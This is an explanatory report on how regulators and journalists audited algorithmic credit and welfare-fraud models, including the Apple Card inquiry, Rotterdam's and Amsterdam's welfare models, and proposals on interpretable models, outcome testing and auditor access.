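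Supervisors have published little about how they use explanations in practice. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, examined explainability more closely where a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors, staff, auditors or FINMA itself. FINMA wanted to know what drove an application's results and how the application behaved under different conditions, so it could judge whether the results were plausible and robust. New York's financial regulator has given a fuller account of one inquiry.

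### New York's Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes the subsequent inquiry into Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions.

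The Department's analysts applied regression, a statistical method, to data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants to estimate whether women did worse than men with the same credit characteristics. They found no violation of fair lending law. The Department also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. In every case the bank could name the factors, such as income, debt or missed payments, and the Department found none of them unlawful. Couples who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for example because only one spouse's name was on the mortgage.

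The explanations helped settle individual complaints, but they could not have cleared the bank of discrimination against women in general. That finding depends on the regression and on the Department's review of the bank's policies. The bank also supplied the factors, and the report does not say whether anyone reran the model to test them or checked the complainants' credit files for mistakes. It does cite a 2013 finding that 5% of consumers had credit report errors serious enough to raise their borrowing costs.

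Outsiders can't check the regression either, because the report gives no estimates, no margins of error and no list of the characteristics the analysts held equal. The choice of characteristics can determine the result. Suppose a bank approves 80% of applicants who have a mortgage in their own name and 50% of those who don't, and that 60% of men and 40% of women have one. The bank then approves 68% of men and 62% of women. A regression would show this gap of six percentage points if it left mortgages out, but no gap if it held them equal. The Department itself warned that lawful variables such as credit history can carry past discrimination into present decisions.

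The inquiry also showed that the law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit but not for setting a low credit limit. Many of the people who complained therefore had no right to the explanations that the Department obtained.

### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of fraud, and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year, sometimes with home visits. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors found that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them. Residents who did not know they had been flagged could not ask for an explanation.

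Journalists later analyzed the model and published their results in 2023. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues report in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that they obtained the source code and the trained model after nearly two years of requests and negotiations. The city refused to release the training data, but accidentally left real records in the code of some charts it sent them.

The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The journalists made copies of the data, changed one or more characteristics for everybody in each copy, and compared how many people the model would flag in each, rather than trying to explain individual scores.

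| Comparison | How much more often the model flagged the group named first |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.25 times |
| People with poor Dutch and people with strong Dutch | 2.22 times |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 times |

This is good evidence that the model penalised people for their sex and their language skills. Comparing real men and women would have been less informative, because other characteristics raised the men's scores and hid part of the effect. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's in the real data, but almost 0.02 higher when the journalists changed nothing except sex. A weakness of the method is that some of the altered records may describe people who are unlikely to exist.

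The journalists could not find out whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men, because the city withheld the labels showing who had committed fraud. They did learn from internal documents that the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. About 21% of recipients investigated at random had broken some rule, so the model would have found perhaps 32 cases per 100 investigations instead of 21.

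Age had by far the largest effect on the scores, and younger people scored higher. The journalists counted the training records and found only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample of that size would have had about 880. The model had therefore learned to score young people higher from very few examples. An auditor could find this shortage in minutes, and retraining with more young people would show whether it caused their high scores. The city's code included a script to test whether the model flagged some groups too often, but Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script. The city said that other internal checks had found bias it couldn't remove.

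### Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its Smart Check model scored new welfare applications and sent those above 0.56 to an investigator. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so a person can see how each one affects the score. It used 15 features and left out gender, nationality and age. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, who both approved, and listed the model in a public register. A council of benefit recipients and advocates called for the project to stop.

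The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It then compared the results for different groups, which Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out in detail. These are the figures for the first version:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
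| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch cases and 47% of the Dutch cases were worth investigating. When these rates differ this much, a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot treat both groups equally on all four measures. If it flagged 40% of each group, and 35% of the flags in each group were wrong, it would wrongly flag 14% of each group. Those people would make up 35% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, but only 26% of the Dutch ones.

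Amsterdam decided to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, so it changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and did the opposite among the rest. In tests, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost disappeared.

The city then piloted the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The bias came back in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, while the chance that a flagged application deserved investigation barely changed. The city stopped the pilot that November, having spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

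Nobody could tell from the model's formula that this would happen, even though anyone could read it. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of recipients. This could explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why the bias changed direction.

Part of the change may have been chance. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%. That 2.2-point gap is smaller than the margin of error of about 3 points for groups of this size. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the gap would be 4.4 points, just outside a margin of about 4. The project's manager wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, which could have settled the matter, but more people would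 have faced needless investigations in the meantime.

Lighthouse Reports also found that the change in weights had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not tested for this. When Amsterdam ended the pilot, it went back to caseworkers who, according to the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch nationals.

### Requiring interpretable models

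Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that firms should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reasoned that a post hoc explanation that agreed with the model in every case would amount to the model itself, so a simpler explanation has to be wrong somewhere. An interpretable model doesn't need a separate explanation that might be unfaithful. Rudin also argued that a carefully built interpretable model is often about as accurate as an opaque one on tabular data with meaningful features, which is the kind of data lenders have.

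The FinRegLab and Stanford tests don't necessarily contradict this. An opaque model outperformed a logistic regression, but the logistic regression used far fewer features, and nobody had tried to build the best possible interpretable model from all the data. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also note a view, from a paper by Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, that complex models may not always predict better.

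Smart Check is the main evidence against relying on interpretable models alone. An auditor could follow its arithmetic and still not know how often it would wrongly flag women. An interpretable credit model would also have refused the applicant because of a stranger's missed payments, and it would have learned from the same faulty labels. Even models of a kind usually considered interpretable can be too large for people to understand. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules or nodes, far fewer than a large decision tree contains.

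A lender with two equally accurate models has little reason to choose the opaque one. A regulator could ask the lender to compare a complex model with simpler ones in a variety of scenarios, as the European Banking Authority has suggested, to show what the extra complexity gains.

### Allowing opaque models with safeguards

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, would go further and sometimes allow a model that doesn't fully meet a supervisor's standards for explainability, because banning better models also has drawbacks. A less accurate model may lead a bank to refuse people who would have repaid, or to lend to people who can't.

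The waiver they propose has strict conditions. The model must perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, and its shortfall in explainability must be limited. The supervisor would also consider how risky the use is. In return, the bank could have to accept several safeguards:

- frequent tests, some by outside firms, of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results
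- continuous monitoring of its output
- stronger data governance and human oversight
- circuit breakers, which automatically stop the model in extreme or unexpected situations.

If the use could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank would also have to be ready to stop using the model as soon as it found a relevant flaw.

They suggest tighter limits where a model determines how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or set a stricter output floor, which keeps a bank's own model from reducing its requirement too far below the result of the standard method. With a floor of 72.5%, the Basel III level, a bank whose standard result is €100 million must hold at least €72.5 million, even if its model produces a figure of €60 million. A floor of 85% would raise that minimum to €85 million.

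Requirements that vary with risk are spreading. Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* (2026) reports that Singapore's financial regulator will let institutions match their approaches to their risk profiles. Supervisors disagree more about models that a bank buys and can't fully examine. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a purchased model unfit for use if the bank that bought it doesn't fully understand it, while Japan's regulator accepts that validation may have to rely on the best information available.

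These safeguards are better at catching sudden failures than small, steady ones. The faulty matching program put false entries in fewer than one in 200 of the lender's files, so a circuit breaker would probably never have tripped. A repeatability test would have returned 560 every time. An output floor protects a bank's depositors but doesn't help people the bank wrongly refused.

A loan officer reviewing the decision might have caught the different date of birth, but only by looking for it. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board doubt the value of putting a person into each decision and think it matters more that somebody remains accountable overall. Accountability would help the refused applicant only if the person responsible had to find and reopen the other 239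 refusals as well.

### Testing outcomes across groups

Outcome testing compares how a system treats different groups, which an auditor can do without understanding the model. It works for everything from a simple scorecard to a language model. Amsterdam discovered through outcome testing that its pilot had failed.

One simple test is the 80% rule, which US agencies adopted for hiring in 1978. The agencies start to suspect discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. Kirat and colleagues describe an employer that hires 50% of its male applicants and 20% of its female ones, a ratio of 0.4. The lender that approves 70% of men and 56% of women has a ratio of exactly 0.8, so it would just pass. Kirat and colleagues note that both lawyers and statisticians dispute the rule, and it would be unwise to decide whether a lender is guilty based on the difference between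 0.79 and 0.81.

Approval rates also don't measure whether the decisions were right. A lender can measure wrongful refusals directly only by lending to some of the people it would have refused. It could approve a small random sample of people just below its threshold and follow their repayments for two years, although it would lose money on some of them. Amsterdam had an easier task because its investigators could recheck applications that the model had flagged, which they did before the pilot, without consequences for the applicants.

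A group comparison cannot settle an individual complaint either. If the lender's 240 refusals based on false entries fell equally on men and women, its approval rates would look fair. In the United States, regulators also have less legal use for such comparisons now that Regulation B no longer covers disparate impact. Group comparisons are still the most direct evidence for questions about groups, provided the regulator chooses its measure before seeing the results. An official who chose among Amsterdam's four measures after seeing the results could have accused the city of bias against either group.

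### Giving auditors direct access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors should have access to a model's internal workings, code, documentation and training data, as well as being able to send it inputs and read its outputs. Auditors with this access can run every test that those with less access can, and can also search the model's parameters for weaknesses or retrain it.

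The Rotterdam investigation supports this argument. Access to the model let the journalists change one characteristic at a time, and access to the data let them count how many young people were missing from it. Explanations of individual predictions would not have let them do either. The journalists still lacked the fraud labels, so they couldn't measure wrongful accusations.

The main objection to full access is that it exposes personal data and trade secrets. As a compromise in Amsterdam, the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and released only totals. The city supplied the numbers of correct and incorrect flags for eight ways of grouping the applicants, at three stages of the project, both before and after it changed the weights. Lighthouse Reports suggests that such arrangements could become a template for auditing public systems.

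This worked because the city cooperated, but it was slow, and the journalists had to trust numbers they could not check against the records. The city also failed to reproduce parts of its own analysis. It couldn't recreate its split between training and test data, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation, and the overall results were similar.

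A financial supervisor could rely less on trust by sending its own staff to run the tests on the firm's computers. But if the firm hasn't kept the old datasets and model versions, even inspectors with unlimited access can't reproduce the original results. Amsterdam would have avoided part of this problem if it had saved one file listing which cases were in the training set.

### Project Noor and the skills of supervisors

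Supervisors also need staff who can use the access they have. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that training staff to understand firms' explanations is "no trivial task" and that even interpretable models can be hard to follow. Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project* sets a more modest standard, under which supervisors need enough technical knowledge to challenge a firm's advanced models but not to build their own.

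The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor* (2025) describes a prototype that combines explanation methods with risk analysis to help supervisors check a bank's model for transparency, fairness and robustness. The hub, part of the Bank for International Settlements, is developing it with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, and the Saudi Central Bank has since joined. Banks would remain responsible for explaining their own models, and Noor is not meant to set a standard.

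李 (2026), in *金管局夥多國開發AI工具包 下季測試明年推出*, quotes the head of the HKMA as saying on 4 September 2026 that the toolkit would be tested in the following quarter and launched early in 2027. According to 香港中通社's *香港金管局參與開發AI工具包 料明年推出* (2026), it should help banks and regulators judge whether a particular use of AI is reliable.

A shared toolkit could prevent a bank from choosing whichever explanation method suits it, since the supervisor would run its own. Authorities could also avoid each writing the same software. How much examiners learn will depend on what the banks let them connect the toolkit to. If an examiner can run the bank's real model on invented applicants, the fairness and robustness tests could reveal a great deal. But if the bank supplies only past scores and its own explanations, the examiner will face the limits that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved for auditors who can't query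 the model.
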